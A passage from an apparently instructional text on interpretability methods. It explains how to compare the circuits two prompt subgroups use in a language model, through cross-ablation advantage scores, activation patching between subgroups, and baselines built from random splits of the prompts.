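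The average own-subgroup advantage combines all four values:

advantage = [(X's components on X − X's components on Y) + (Y's components on Y − Y's components on X)] / 2

In the real case it is [(2.0 − 0.2) + (1.9 − 0.3)]/2 = 1.7. In the false case it is [(1.6 − 1.2) + (0.4 − 0.8)]/2 = 0.

An advantage of zero doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same. If all four values are small, backup heads may be compensating for whichever set is missing, and the researcher should ablate both sets together. The components may also be too coarse to reveal a difference, as heads and MLP blocks were when Li and Subramani compared tasks.

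### Exchanging activity and comparing random groups

Two subgroups can use the same heads but send different signals through them, which ablation may not reveal. To check, the researcher can patch a head's activity from an X prompt into a Y prompt with the same answer, then compare the result with a patch between two Y prompts. The patch has to come before the point where the model has worked out the answer, or it will succeed regardless of the mechanism. If both patches do equally little harm, the signals are probably interchangeable at that point. If the patch between subgroups does more harm, the signals differ, but they could still be different inputs to one rule, as with the position signal in IOI.

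**Comparing the subgroups with random groups** rules out differences that any division of the prompts would produce. The researcher randomly divides the same prompts into groups of the same sizes, searches for circuits again and repeats the two-by-two ablation. If 100 random divisions all give an advantage between −0.3 and 0.3, an advantage of 1.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If many of them give 1.7, the result isn't evidence of a difference specific to the chosen subgroups. Random groups don't control for other properties that differ between the subgroups, such as prompt length or the object being given, so the researcher also has to match the prompts on those properties.
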